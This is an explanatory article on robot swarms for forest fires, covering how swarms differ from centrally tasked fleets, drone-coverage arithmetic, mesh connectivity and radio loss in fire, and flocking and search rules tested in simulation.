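# Robot swarms for forest fires and other hazards: how collective behaviour arises and why it is hard to verify

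## What is a robot swarm, and why send one into a fire?

A robot swarm is a group of many robots that coordinate through local sensing and local messages, without a central controller. The idea comes from social animals. An ant colony has no "brain" ant and no chain of command, as Winfield (2017) points out in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, yet ants build complex nests. Swarm robotics, which tries to produce this kind of coordination in machines, began with a handful of experiments in the 1990s. Swarm-bots, a European project that ran from 2001 to 2005, used up to 20 robots that could grip one another and work as one larger machine. About a decade later, researchers had 1,024 Kilobots, very simple robots built for such research, assemble themselves into given shapes. As late as 2020, Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni wrote in *Reflections on the future of swarm robotics* that they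 knew of no real-world application.

*Swarm Robotics* (Şahin, 2005) gives a working definition of the field as the study of how to design large numbers of relatively simple, physical robots so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from their interactions with one another and with their surroundings. It adds five criteria. The robots are autonomous and can act on the world, which rules out a network of fixed sensors. There are many of them, or the method would at least work with many (Şahin thought most people would accept 10 to 20 as a swarm). They come in a few large groups of identical machines, unlike a robot football team with roles assigned before the match. A single robot cannot do the task alone, or does it inefficiently. Each robot senses and communicates only locally. Şahin allows a global radio channel for loading a common program onto all the robots, but not for coordinating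 them.

The fourth criterion is relative to the task, so even a sophisticated drone can belong to a swarm, because no single drone can watch a whole forest. Şahin meant the criteria to measure how swarm-like a system is, and warned against using them as a checklist. Later surveys keep the core of this definition. In *Swarm robotics*, Brambilla and colleagues (2013) name simple rules and local interactions as the means and robust, scalable, flexible group behaviour as the aim. Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2021), in *Swarm Robotics*, likewise take their rules from self-organising animal groups. In practice, whether a system counts as a swarm depends mostly on four conditions: autonomous robots, local sensing and communication, no central control, and cooperation on a task.

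### Starlings and light shows

A flock of starlings swells, folds and turns as if it were one body, although no bird leads it or carries a plan of its shape. The shape results from each bird responding to what is near it. This is an example of emergence, in which interactions between individuals produce a group-level pattern that no individual's rules contain. The process behind emergence is self-organisation, in which the parts produce order using only local information, without central control. We can therefore describe the flock at two levels. At the individual level, each bird has a position, a speed and some neighbours. At the group level, the flock has properties such as an outline and an average direction, which belong to no single bird.

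Several hundred drones in a light show can draw a bird in the sky too. Vega and Nowzari (2025) compare the two in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* and report that engineers tend to call both swarms, while biologists tend to reject the light show. The biologists have the better case, because the two differ in how the picture forms rather than in how it looks.

Vega and Nowzari illustrate this with robots that drive in a circle. In one version, each robot controls only how it turns and has one sensor, which detects whether another robot is in a cone ahead of it. The robot turns one way at full rate if it detects another robot, and the other way at full rate if it doesn't. The group ends up circling, although nothing in the rule specifies a circle or a centre. In another version, the robots circle without sensing each other. An observer who records every position sees the same motion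 in both versions, so an observer cannot tell from footage of drones in formation whether a product is a swarm. Disturbing the system is more informative, because systems that look alike under controlled conditions can respond very differently to a disturbance.

The definition of emergence does not need to include surprise to the observer, though some writers require it. If it did, a flock would stop being emergent once somebody understood it. Surprise still matters for safety. Vega and Nowzari's test for a swarm is also too strict for fire work, because it excludes groups that mix different kinds of robot and groups whose robots have a built-in target formation. Anyone who builds a swarm for fires wants a particular outcome, and may well want small scouts and heavier water carriers in the same group. The Swarmanoid project of 2006 to 2010 already combined flying, climbing and wheeled robots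 in one search-and-retrieve task.

An engineer can program only the individual robots, but the customer wants a result from the whole group, such as "find every new fire within ten minutes". Dorigo and colleagues call connecting these two levels the micro-macro problem and consider it probably the hardest part of the field.

### Swarm or fleet?

A centrally tasked fleet is a set of robots that receive their tasks from one operator or one planning program, even if each flies itself. Many systems marketed as swarms are fleets of this kind. Built In's *What Is a Drone Swarm?* (2026), an explainer for technology readers, describes drones "controlled by a sole command center", which is close to the opposite of Şahin's definition. *Swarm Control with RRT-APF Planning and FNN Task Allocation* (2025) cites Amazon's more than 750,000 warehouse robots as an example of an industrial swarm, but Zhou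 and Hunt's *Facultative Swarming* (2026) uses warehouse systems as its standard case of central planning. In its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023) on drone swarms, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, includes any technology that coordinates at least three drones. That scope is reasonable for policy, but it covers both centrally tasked fleets and swarms in Şahin's sense.

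*Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* (Schranz, Umlauft and colleagues, 2020) surveys research platforms and products and finds that companies across industry borrow parts of swarm algorithms but run them under central control. It gives three main reasons. Behaviour that emerges from local interactions is hard to predict, so it is hard to prove fit for use. Existing communication systems often do not suit robot-to-robot messaging, which pushes designs back towards a central hub. Testing a swarm in a working plant is usually too risky, and simulations may not be accurate enough to replace the test. The companies' choice is reasonable, because a central planner with complete information can compute near-optimal routes that an engineer can check.

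The price is dependence on the link. Zhou and Hunt describe centralised systems as brittle when communication channels saturate or fail, and pure swarms as giving up the overall optimum and the formal checks that industrial certification demands. They propose robots that run as a fleet while conditions allow and fall back to swarming when they do not. The choice is a comparison of two costs, made separately for each robot or region:

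$$J_C = E_C + \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{S}, \qquad J_D = E_D + \gamma\,\Phi$$

The cost of central control, $J_C$, is the ordinary cost of carrying out the plan, $E_C$, plus a weighted sum of local stresses $\mathbf{S}$, such as a weak signal or an overloaded planner. The cost of decentralised control, $J_D$, is the loss from using cruder local rules, $E_D$, plus the expected effort $\gamma\Phi$ of reconciling everyone's information afterwards. When $J_C$ exceeds $J_D$ by a set margin, that region switches to decentralised control. Switching back has its own margin, so that an unstable radio link does not make the drones alternate between modes. The proof of concept deals with congestion in a warehouse, so for fires this remains a design idea. It shows that "swarm" can name a mode of operation, and a fire service can ask a vendor which mode a product is in when radio contact is lost.

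The distinction also affects what we can conclude from demonstrations. Firehouse's *Fire Tech Brief* (2025), written for fire crews, treats the spread of aerial light shows as a sign that emergency swarms are coming. A light show proves that hundreds of drones can fly to planned positions in good conditions, but it doesn't show whether they could operate behind a ridge, in smoke, with an outdated plan.

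### Three claims in favour of swarms

Şahin names robustness, scalability and flexibility as the reasons to want a swarm, having observed all three in insects.

Robustness means the group keeps working, perhaps less well, when individuals fail or the surroundings change. Şahin gives four reasons for it: another robot can replace a lost one, coordination doesn't depend on any single part, simple machines have less to go wrong, and many sensors together give a cleaner signal than one. Scalability means the same coordination method works over a wide range of group sizes. Flexibility means the same robots can take on very different tasks by changing how they coordinate, as ants do when they forage separately, drag large prey together or link their bodies into chains.

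These claims need to be tested in robots. According to Dorigo and colleagues, one lesson of the field's first two decades is that swarms are not automatically fault-tolerant or scalable and need careful design to become so. They use "fault tolerance" for surviving broken parts and "robustness" for coping with unforeseen conditions, but in a sales brochure "robust" may refer to either.

Each claim can be tested by measuring how the swarm performs. Testers can ground a third of the drones during a search and measure how much later the group finds the fire. They can double the number of drones and see whether the search time falls or the drones get in each other's way. They can also change the task from searching to carrying water. Şahin's argument for robustness works best for robots that fail by stopping. A drone that stays in the air and keeps reporting a nonexistent fire is a harder case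 and needs separate tests.

### What a young fire demands

The first reason to use a robot swarm is to find fires sooner. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on wildfire detection reports at least 30 deaths in the 2025 Los Angeles County fires, with losses that could exceed $130 billion, and says earlier detection could save lives. Satellites and ground patrols are the traditional means of detection, but Baydemir (2026), in *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures for wildfire detection and suppression*, judges them insufficient because they are slow and work poorly in bad weather. A fire is easiest to put out in its first minutes, when it is still tiny and must be found within a large area.

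Smoke also degrades images from ordinary cameras. Thermal infrared cameras generally see through it better, according to Baydemir, but a hot surface that is not burning can look like a fire in their images. At some hours, an object and its background also reach the same temperature, which removes the contrast between them.

Communications fail too. Zhou and Hunt note that a group of robots may lose its connection to the central node when it passes behind terrain, and that planners should expect this as a normal part of such missions. A drone that can act only on instructions is of little use at the fire once it loses that connection.

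Heat endangers crews and damages machines that come close. Şahin thought swarms were suited to dangerous work, such as mine clearance, because each robot is expendable. The same reasoning applies to fires as long as the drones are cheap, although a crashed drone with a burning battery in dry brush is also a hazard.

Enthusiasts tend to overlook how little water a small drone can carry. A litre of water weighs a kilogram, so a drone that can lift ten kilograms can carry at most ten litres. Small drones therefore have a chance of stopping a fire only if they reach it while it is very small or arrive in large numbers, which makes response time important.

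### How many drones?

A rough calculation gives the scale. What follows is arithmetic on assumed figures, not a measurement. Suppose a drone flies at 72 km/h and its sensor covers a strip 0.5 km wide. It scans 72 × 0.5 = 36 km² an hour, or 6 km² in ten minutes. To pass over every part of a 1,000 km² forest every ten minutes takes 1,000 ÷ 6, or about 167 drones. In general,

$$N = \frac{A}{v\,w\,T}$$

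where $A$ is the area, $v$ the speed, $w$ the width of the strip and $T$ the time between visits. Relaxing $T$ to an hour brings the number down to 28.

The figure of 167 holds only if no two drones ever cover the same ground and none ever lands. If half of them are charging at any moment, the forest needs about 333. A lack of coordination raises the number even more. If the 167 drones flew at random instead of dividing up the forest, their strips would overlap so much that in any ten minutes they would cover only about 63% of it (the share is $1 - e^{-1}$). Covering 95% that way would take about 500 drones in the air, three times as many as with good coordination.

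The size of the forest is a reason to use many drones, but not by itself a reason to decentralise their coordination. A central planner is good at dividing a known map into 167 strips, and with working radio links a centrally controlled fleet would probably do this better than a swarm. The case for local control depends on how the drones cope when the plan fails because some of them drop out, smoke closes off part of the map, the radio link fails or the fire moves.

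By the same arithmetic, fixed sensors are a better choice for the routine watch. If a square forest of 1,000 km² has four drone stations, one in the middle of each quarter, no point is more than 11.2 km from a station, and a drone at 72 km/h covers that distance in a little over nine minutes. When a fixed sensor raises the alarm, four waiting drones can be overhead about as soon as 167 patrolling ones. This shifts the expense to the sensors. Sensors that detect a fire within 500 metres each cover about 0.8 km², so the forest would need at least 1,270 of them, and more because their circles must overlap to leave no gaps. Cameras on towers see further where the terrain allows. GAO says it is hard to know which combination of detection technologies is best or most cost-effective, partly because some are still being assessed, and adds that they compete for money with other prevention work such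 as clearing vegetation.

Unlike fixed sensors, the robots in a swarm can gather at the source of a problem, which Şahin saw as the main advantage of a swarm over a sensor network. One drone is enough to check an alarm, but attacking a fire ten litres at a time takes many. They have to divide the work among themselves on the spot, possibly with no link to the station that launched them.

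## How do the robots communicate?

Drones that divide up a fire among themselves need some way to influence one another's choices, and radio messages are only one option. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* distinguishes direct communication, in which robots exchange information without touching, from physical pushing and pulling and from indirect communication through changes to the environment. Drones have good reason to avoid contact, but they can still observe one another, broadcast messages, relay messages for others, or leave something behind for others to find.

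### Watching the neighbours

A robot can coordinate with its neighbours without receiving messages. It picks them out in its camera image, estimates their direction and distance, and adjusts its course, much as a starling does. In *SCIoI's David Mezey's work on the front page*, Science of Intelligence describes robots that move as a group, each using only what it sees.

The information is only as old as the last image and the time needed to process it. The range is short, though. At 500 metres, a drone half a metre wide spans about two pixels of an ordinary camera's image (1,920 pixels across a 60° view). Trees, ridges, darkness and smoke also hide it. A drone can see that its neighbour has turned, but it can't tell whether the cause was a fire, a low battery or a tree in the way.

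### Short-range broadcast

A robot has to send a message to give the reason for a turn. If it broadcasts the message, every robot in range can receive it. A Kilobot broadcasts with an infrared light on its underside. As *Multiscale Modelling and Analysis of Collective Decision Making in Swarm Robotics* explains, the light bounces off a reflective table, and a neighbour uses the brightness to estimate how far away the sender is. Each message holds nine bytes, enough for a position and a short code, and travels about 10 cm.

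Drones communicate by radio, and the type of radio limits what they can send. *Communication Channel Modelling of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2026) compares Wi-Fi at 2.4 GHz with LoRa, a slow, low-power radio format, at 868 MHz. Wi-Fi carries more data for the same transmitting power, while LoRa generally reaches further. A swarm could therefore send coordinates by LoRa but would need something like Wi-Fi for video. LoRa messages also take a long time to send, and *Dataset and UAV Propagation Channel Modeling for LoRa* (2025) reports that this makes them very sensitive to changes along the path. A drone that flies behind a hill halfway through a message may lose all of it.

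A radio's range depends on its antenna, height and surroundings as well as its format, so advertised ranges need checking on the actual equipment. *WaggleNet* (2025) tested LoRa sensors for beehives and found reliable reception up to 110 metres among buildings and 150 metres in an open field. Drones with a clear view of one another should have a much longer range than small boxes near the ground.

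Broadcast positions also go out of date quickly. At 72 km/h a drone flies 20 metres a second, so a position half a second old is off by 10 metres. Sending positions more often keeps them current but fills the channel, and when two robots in range transmit at once, a listener may receive neither message. This gets worse as the group grows, which is a problem for a technology that its supporters say will scale. *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (2025) recommends that robots limit what they send, to whom and how often, according to the task.

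### Relays, and how many neighbours are enough

A message can travel beyond one robot's range if others repeat it. Suppose a drone finds a fire and broadcasts its position with the time and a message number. Each drone that hears the message repeats it only if the number is new to that drone. The resulting network is called a mesh. According to *Usage of Evolutionary Algorithms in Swarm Robotics and Design Problems*, swarms use mesh networks because they have no fixed structure, so robots can join, leave or move without disrupting communication.

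Each repetition, or hop, adds delay. If every drone waits half a second before repeating a message, the message takes five seconds to cross ten hops. This delay hardly matters when reporting the position of a fire, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second will have moved 100 metres by then. Relayed drone positions are therefore too out of date to use for avoiding collisions.

The main way a mesh fails is by splitting into pieces. How likely this is depends on the average number of neighbours each robot has in range:

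$$d = \lambda \pi r^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of robots per square kilometre and $r$ is the radio range in kilometres. With 100 robots over 100 km², $\lambda$ is 1. A range of 1 km gives each robot about 3.1 neighbours on average, and a range of 2 km gives about 12.6. Robots near the edge have fewer, so in a square area the true averages are nearer 2.9 and 10.4.

In the standard model, which scatters robots at random over a very large area, the network changes character at about 4.5 neighbours. Below that figure it consists of separate islands. Above it, one connected group takes in a substantial share of all the robots. *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest* (2012), which uses the same mathematics for flight between trees, reports a value between 4.508 and 4.515 from computer sampling, with 99.99% confidence. Strict proof places it only between 2.184 and 10.558. (Readers who look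 up the threshold may find a figure of about 1.13. Mertens and Moore (2012), in *Continuum Percolation Thresholds in Two Dimensions*, work with overlapping discs, each with half the radius of a radio link, which makes the number four times smaller.)

With 1 km radios, the example swarm therefore splits into groups that cannot communicate with each other. The swarm becomes connected at a range of about 1.2 km, so 2 km radios connect it with range to spare. With 1 km radios, a swarm over the same forest would need about 144 drones to be connected.

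A large connected group can still leave some robots out. At an average of 3.1 neighbours per robot, about four robots in 100 have nobody in range. *Bootstrap Percolation on Random Geometric Graphs* (2012) gives the threshold for connecting every robot as an average of $\ln n$ neighbours, where $n$ is the number of robots. This is 4.6 for 100 robots and 6.9 for 1,000. These thresholds are sharp only for very large groups. In a swarm of 100, connectivity increases gradually as the average number of neighbours rises.

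Real swarms also don't scatter at random. Drones placed exactly 1 km apart on a grid would form one network using radios with a 1 km range, with only four neighbours each, but any drift apart would break links. Drones that gather at a fire leave the outlying ones cut off. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* reports tests in which floating robots had to gather in one cluster. All three runs with four robots succeeded, but only two of three succeeded with six robots and two of three with eight. Robots that start out of range or lose contact can end up in separate clusters.

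Moving robots can carry information across gaps in the network. In *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* (2021), only a small and constantly changing part of the swarm was in contact at any moment, yet the robots learned from one another to gather in the light. Carrying information this way takes time. A drone that has to fly 5 km at 72 km/h to deliver a message delivers it more than four minutes late. Another option is to station drones as relays. *Optimized Deployment of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles for Wildfire Detection and Monitoring* (2021) plans for hovering drones with 10-watt repeaters that reach 20 km over flat, open ground. However, a relay makes the swarm more dependent on a single machine, which a swarm is meant to avoid.

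### Marks that others can read

Ants communicate by leaving a chemical, called a pheromone, on the ground, where other ants later smell it. This is an example of stigmergy, in which one individual changes the environment and others respond to the change, so the sender and receiver never need to meet.

Drones can imitate insects' pheromone trails with a virtual map. Each drone stores a grid of the forest and writes a number into a cell when it has searched there or found heat. When drones meet, they exchange maps. The numbers shrink with time so that old marks have less influence. With a half-life of ten minutes, a mark keeps one eighth of its strength after half an hour. The half-life has to suit the fire. If "searched" marks last too long, drones stay away from ground where a new fire has started, and if they fade too quickly, drones search the same ground again. When drones merge maps,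 keeping the most recent value for each cell is safer than adding the values, because adding two copies of the same mark doubles it even though no drone has seen anything new.

Drones store virtual pheromones only in memory and share them by radio, whereas an ant's pheromone stays on the ground even after the ant dies. Sharing therefore fails when the radio does, and two separated groups will soon hold different maps.

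Grasso and Innocente (2021), in *Stigmergy-based collision-avoidance algorithm for self-organising swarms*, put the mark into the air itself. Every drone transmits a continuous signal, and every drone measures the total strength of all the signals at eight points around its position. The total is highest where drones are crowded. Each drone works out in which direction the strength rises and steers the other way:

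$$\sigma(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_m \left(\frac{r_0}{r_m}\right)^2, \qquad \mathbf{q} = \mathbf{x} - k\,\nabla\sigma(\mathbf{x})$$

The total signal strength $\sigma$ at the drone's position $\mathbf{x}$ is the sum of the signals from all the drones. Each signal weakens with the square of the distance $r_m$ to its sender, relative to a small reference radius $r_0$. The point $\mathbf{q}$ lies in the direction where $\sigma$ falls fastest, and the constant $k$ sets its distance from the drone. The drone then aims for a point weighted 70% towards $\mathbf{q}$ and 30% towards its original target, such as a fire or a water source. It never identifies its neighbours or determines their exact positions.

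Grasso and Innocente tested the rule in a simulation of drones fighting a fire in a flat area 100 metres square. They varied the flying speed and the number of measurements per second. The middle column of the table gives the distance a drone flies between two measurements, which is its speed divided by the number of measurements per second.

| Speed (m/s) | Measurements per second | Metres flown between measurements | Collisions | Mission length (s) |
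|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.17 | 0 | 551 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.33 | 7 | 264 |
| 30 | 80 | 0.38 | 1 | 127 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.40 | 36 | 159 |
| 15 | 30 | 0.50 | 244 | 182 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 243 | 167 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.67 | 1,019 | 169 |

Two missions flown at different speeds had almost the same number of collisions when the drones in both missions moved half a metre between measurements. Collisions depend on how far a drone moves before it updates its information, so a faster drone needs proportionally more frequent measurements.

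The experiment left out much of what drones would face in a real forest. The drones moved in two dimensions with perfect measurements and no flight dynamics, and they survived every collision. Grasso and Innocente did not compare the rule with any other method. The drones also still reported the fires they found directly to the whole swarm. Stigmergy is a slightly loose term for the method, because the mark disappears as soon as its sender stops transmitting. A drone with a broken transmitter becomes undetectable to the others, and reflections from the ground could make drones detect crowds that aren't there.

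### What forest and fire do to a link

Two drones above the treetops often have a clear line of sight, which carries a radio signal well. *Communication Channel Modelling of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* warns that terrain, vegetation, ground reflections and the angle of an antenna can weaken the signal, so figures from clear conditions may not apply elsewhere. Flying higher makes a clear path more likely. In *FRSICL* (2025), which models a drone collecting data from ground sensors at a wildfire, the chance of a clear path depends on the surroundings and on the drone's angle above the horizon, measured from the sensor. A drone 100 metres up is at 45° when it is 100 metres away across the ground, but at less than 6° when it is a kilometre away, and the signal then has to pass through many more trees.

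A ridge can also cut off several drones at once. *Dataset and UAV Propagation Channel Modeling for LoRa* modelled how strongly signal losses at different places are correlated, using four separate receivers on a campus and drones both in and out of sight. Where losses are correlated, a second drone close to the first is a poor backup because it may lose its signal at the same time.

Fire also weakens radio signals, mainly because of free electrons rather than smoke. *Modelling of Radiowave Propagation Through Small-scale Forest Fire* (Faria, Vala and colleagues, 2022) explains that burning plants release potassium, calcium and magnesium, which lose electrons in the heat. These electrons absorb part of the radio wave. In the paper's simulation of eight small burning pines, the loss at 385 MHz reached 12 decibels (dB) in places, but 95% of the values were below 1.5 dB. The worst losses were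 just over a metre above the ground. The paper also cites measured losses of 1.6 to 5.8 dB in a controlled fire of pine litter. Slopes can add to the loss. In the simulation of a small fire spreading uphill in *Radiowave Propagation Modelling of Dual Wildfire Front Spreading over Hilly Terrain* (Faria, 2021), the total loss was 3.5 dB at 700 MHz, about 2.5 dB of it due to the slope.

In open air, a loss of 6 dB halves a radio's range, which cuts the number of neighbours to a quarter. If every link in the example swarm lost that much, its 2 km radios would reach only 1 km and the network would no longer be connected. However, the loss affects only links that pass through the flames, and most drones can fly above the flames. Ground robots and crews with handheld radios are more affected. In Grasso and Innocente's scheme, a drone whose signal lost an extra 12 dB would appear four times as far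 away as it is.

The evidence from large fires is weak. *Radiowave propagation measurements and prediction in bushfires* (Mphale, 2008) describes the reports of radio failure as mostly anecdotal, because very intense fires are too dangerous for measuring equipment. Mphale instead calculated the losses in such fires as about 1.45 dB per metre at 1,600 K (about 1,330 °C), decreasing with height above the burning zone. The measurements also disagree. *Radio Experiments With Fire* (Boan, 2007) reports losses in particular frequency bands in three small fires, while Mphale (2007) cites earlier microwave tests over burning vegetation that showed no significant loss. *A Framework for the Analysis of Wildfire Effects in Emergency Communication Systems* (Leonor, Fernandes and colleagues) calculates that over 80% of Portugal is normally in view of at least ten emergency base stations, but warns that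 a fire's plume could create zones without radio. Ridges are probably a more common problem than fire for drones in the air. Links also fail for other reasons. In *The Next Generation of Wildland Firefighting Tools*, Hutchens (2022), a fire lieutenant who took part in real swarm flights, lists lost communication among the problems he met.

When drones lose satellite positioning, the radio still works, but the positions they send are wrong. A drone that misjudges its own position by 200 metres sends the others to the wrong place and marks the wrong cells on the map. Robots can partly make up for this by working out their positions from one another. *Decentralised construction of a global coordinate system in a large swarm* (2025) shows up to 200 Kilobots building a shared coordinate system, although they could not tell which direction a message came from. The Kilobots stood in a regular formation,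 which drones at a fire won't keep. A fire crew would also need to match those coordinates to locations on the ground, for instance by using a landmark.

### When fewer links work better

Having more neighbours can also make robots perform worse at a task, as Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) found in *When less is more*. They placed 50 Kilobots in an area one metre square and had them agree on the best of several sites, a stand-in for choosing where a forest fire most urgently needs attention. The robots began in agreement on a site of quality 0.6. Then a site of quality 0.8 appeared, and a run succeeded if, on average, more than 80% of the robots favoured the new site during the last ten minutes.

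The swarm switched to the better site in every run when the robots had a communication range of 10 cm, but it did not switch reliably when each robot could receive messages from all the others. Talamali and colleagues ran each condition six times with real robots and 100 times in simulation. By the formula above, the short-range robots had about 1.6 neighbours on average, far too few for a connected network, but they kept meeting new ones as they moved.

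A short communication range helps the swarm switch to a better site because of how the robots handle messages. Each robot periodically picks one of the messages it has received, at random, and only that one influences it. Robots send messages more often for better sites, so a robot that has just discovered the better site sends slightly more often than the others. If every robot can reach every other, though, its message competes with those of 48 other robots, and the discoverer itself receives almost only messages for the old site, so it soon gives up its discovery. With a short range, the discoverer often meets one robot at a time, and that robot has no other message to pick, so a small local group that favours the better site forms and grows.

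The simplest of their models shows the same effect. Leaving out the robots that discover the site for themselves, the share $x$ that favours the new site changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = \frac{Ay}{1+Ay}\,q_x x - \frac{Ax}{1+Ax}\,q_y y, \qquad A = k\pi r^2 S$$

where $y$ is the share that favours the old site, $q_x$ and $q_y$ are the two qualities, $S$ is the number of robots, $r$ is their range and $k$ reflects how quickly they mix. When $A$ is small, the rate is close to $Axy(q_x - q_y)$. This is positive whenever the new site is better, so even a tiny minority grows. When $A$ is very large, the rate approaches $q_x x - q_y y$, and the larger group usually wins. With qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the new site needs about 43% of the robots before its support grows by persuasion.

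The result applies to robots that vote based on noisy measurements. Talamali and colleagues also found that plain information spreads fastest when all robots are connected, that robots with perfect sensors can do well without communicating, and that a very short communication range slows the switch. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* presents the study as disproving the theory that more connections always improve the exchange of information, which blurs the difference between spreading information and changing a group's decision. *Balancing Collective Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Agent and Multi-Robot Systems* instead distinguishes settings that stay the same, where maximum sharing helps, from changing ones, where robots have to control how much they share.

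A fire swarm has to spread reports of new fires and decide where to send water, and it can use a different communication range for each. A report of a new fire should go through the mesh to every drone as fast as possible. Drones should share their votes on which fire should get the most water only with near neighbours, so that a few drones with fresh information can still change the decision when the wind turns.

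## How do local rules make drones search a forest and attack a fire together?

A drone that has received its neighbours' positions still needs a rule for changing course in response. A fire mission needs rules for at least three jobs: preventing collisions between drones that travel together, spreading drones out to search, and sending some to a fire while others keep searching. Engineers have written such rules by hand, often basing them on animal behaviour, and have tested them far more in simulation than in flight.

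### Flying as a group

The best-known rules for moving as a group come from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock without scripting each bird's path, so he gave every simulated bird the same three rules. Each bird avoids collisions with neighbours and obstacles, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and stays close by heading for the centre of the birds nearby. Engineers now call these rules separation, alignment and cohesion. An ACM SIGGRAPH teaching page with the same title lists them in order of precedence, with collision avoidance first. Separation creates a minimum distance between neighbours, and alignment tends to preserve it, because birds that fly at the same velocity don't get closer.

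Many later programs add the three rules together instead of ranking them:

$$\mathbf{a}_i = k_s\sum_j \frac{\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j}{|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j|^2} + k_a(\bar{\mathbf{v}}-\mathbf{v}_i) + k_c(\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the acceleration of bird $i$, $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are its position and velocity, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ are the averages over its neighbours. The constants $k_s$, $k_a$ and $k_c$ set the strength of separation, alignment and cohesion.

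Unlike a simulated bird, which has its neighbours' exact current positions, a drone has only approximate, slightly outdated ones. It also can't stop instantly, so it corrects too late and then overcorrects, and its neighbours react to both errors. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues report in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (2018) that flocking rules which are stable in idealised simulations tend to oscillate under realistic delays and limits on acceleration. Roboticists call this loss of performance between simulation and hardware the reality gap. The group had encountered it earlier, when it flew ten drones outdoors with a method that didn't scale beyond 4 metres per second.

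Their main addition was to base alignment on braking distance. Two drones that are far apart can safely fly at different velocities, but two that are close together can't. In its simplest form, the largest safe difference in velocity is

$$\Delta v_{\max} = \sqrt{2a\,(r-r_0)}$$

where $r$ is the distance between the drones, $r_0$ is the gap they must keep and $a$ is the rate at which a drone can slow down. If $a$ is 2 m/s², a drone with 9 metres to spare may approach its neighbour at 6 m/s, and one with a single metre to spare may approach at only 2 m/s. A drone that exceeds the limit shifts its velocity towards its neighbour's until it is back within it. Walls work the same way, with the drone aligning itself to an imaginary neighbour at the wall that moves inwards.

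The faster a drone flies, the farther it travels before it reacts to delayed information, and the more room it needs to brake. Suppose again that a drone can slow down at 2 m/s² and that its information is one second old, the delay that Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated. At 8 m/s, it needs 24 metres to stop: 8 metres before it reacts and 16 while it brakes. At 32 m/s, it needs 288 metres. When Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated flocks at 32 m/s, they raised the communication range from 80 to 320 metres and widened the flying area from 250 metres to a kilometre.

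The complete model has many interdependent constants, so the group tuned them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly tries sets of values and derives new ones from the best. Each set controlled 100 simulated drones for ten minutes. Its score was the product of six numbers between 0 and 1, which measured things including collisions, alignment, speed and whether any drones had become separated. One tuning run took 15,000 simulated flights and two to six days on a supercomputer. The tuning produced a gentler, longer-range separation rule than the designers had expected. It also tended to pack the drones tightly, because a dense flock scored well on alignment and connection even with an occasional collision. The group therefore increased the spacing by hand before flying real drones.

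They then flew 30 quadcopters without a central controller in a bounded outdoor area with obstacles. The drones flew at up to 8 m/s, according to the project page of Vásárhelyi and colleagues. It was the largest flight of its kind reported at the time. *Chattering drone swarms, synchronized flight*, an account from ELTE, the researchers' university, mentions 1,000 drones, but those were simulated.

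Flocking suits the journey to a fire better than the search for one. With the sensor from the first section, which covers a strip 500 metres wide, 30 drones in a flock 100 metres across scan a strip about 600 metres wide. If the same drones flew side by side without overlap, they would scan a strip 15 kilometres wide.

### Spreading out to search

The simplest way to make a flock search an area is to drop cohesion and keep separation. In *Wildfire detection in large-scale environments using force-based control for swarms of UAVs*, Tzoumas, Pitonakova and colleagues (2023) tested this and three other rules in a simulated 651-by-651-kilometre square, the area of California. (A UAV, or uncrewed aerial vehicle, is a drone.) They modelled a fixed-wing aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan, a cruising speed of 40 m/s and a range of 1,000 kilometres. All the aircraft started from a central base and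 searched for 24 hours. A fire counted as found once an aircraft came within 6 kilometres of it. They ran each test 50 times, with 10 to 50 aircraft.

Under the first rule, a random walk, each aircraft receives a random push every few seconds and avoids other aircraft only when they are within a kilometre. Even 50 aircraft found only 48% of the fires this way. For the second rule, dispersion, the team only increased the avoidance distance to 5 kilometres. With that change, 30 aircraft found 83% of the fires.

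The third rule, pheromone avoidance, marks where each aircraft has been with virtual pheromones like those in the previous section. Other aircraft steer away from the marks until they expire. With 20 aircraft the swarm found 80% of the fires, and with 50 it found all of them. With 30 aircraft, marks that lasted one hour worked best. The swarm found 84% of the fires when the marks lasted two hours and only 62% when they lasted six, because old trails hemmed the aircraft in.

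The fourth rule, dynamic space partition, was new and did best. Each aircraft has a virtual point on the map, and the points arrange themselves before the aircraft search. Two points push each other apart if they are closer than a distance $R$ and pull each other together if they are further apart, with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. They settle into a roughly hexagonal pattern. Each aircraft flies to its own point, wanders randomly around it for about three hours, returns to the point and starts again. For an area $A$ and $N$ aircraft, the spacing works out as

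$$R = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\sqrt{3}}\,\frac{A}{N}}$$

or about 156 kilometres for 20 aircraft. With this rule 20 aircraft found 82% of the fires, 30 found 96%, and 40 or more found them all.

Tzoumas and colleagues did not compare these figures with a perfect sweep. An aircraft that detects fires 6 kilometres to either side scans a strip 12 kilometres wide. At 144 km/h it covers about 41,500 km² in a day, so 11 aircraft flying parallel strips could scan the whole area once in 24 hours, leaving aside the flight out from the base. Twenty aircraft could scan nearly twice the area in a day. Even if their strips fell at random across the map, they would cover about 86% of it, slightly more than the 82% that the partition achieved. The partition therefore seems to prevent the crowding that weakens a random walk, without making the search inside each region more systematic.

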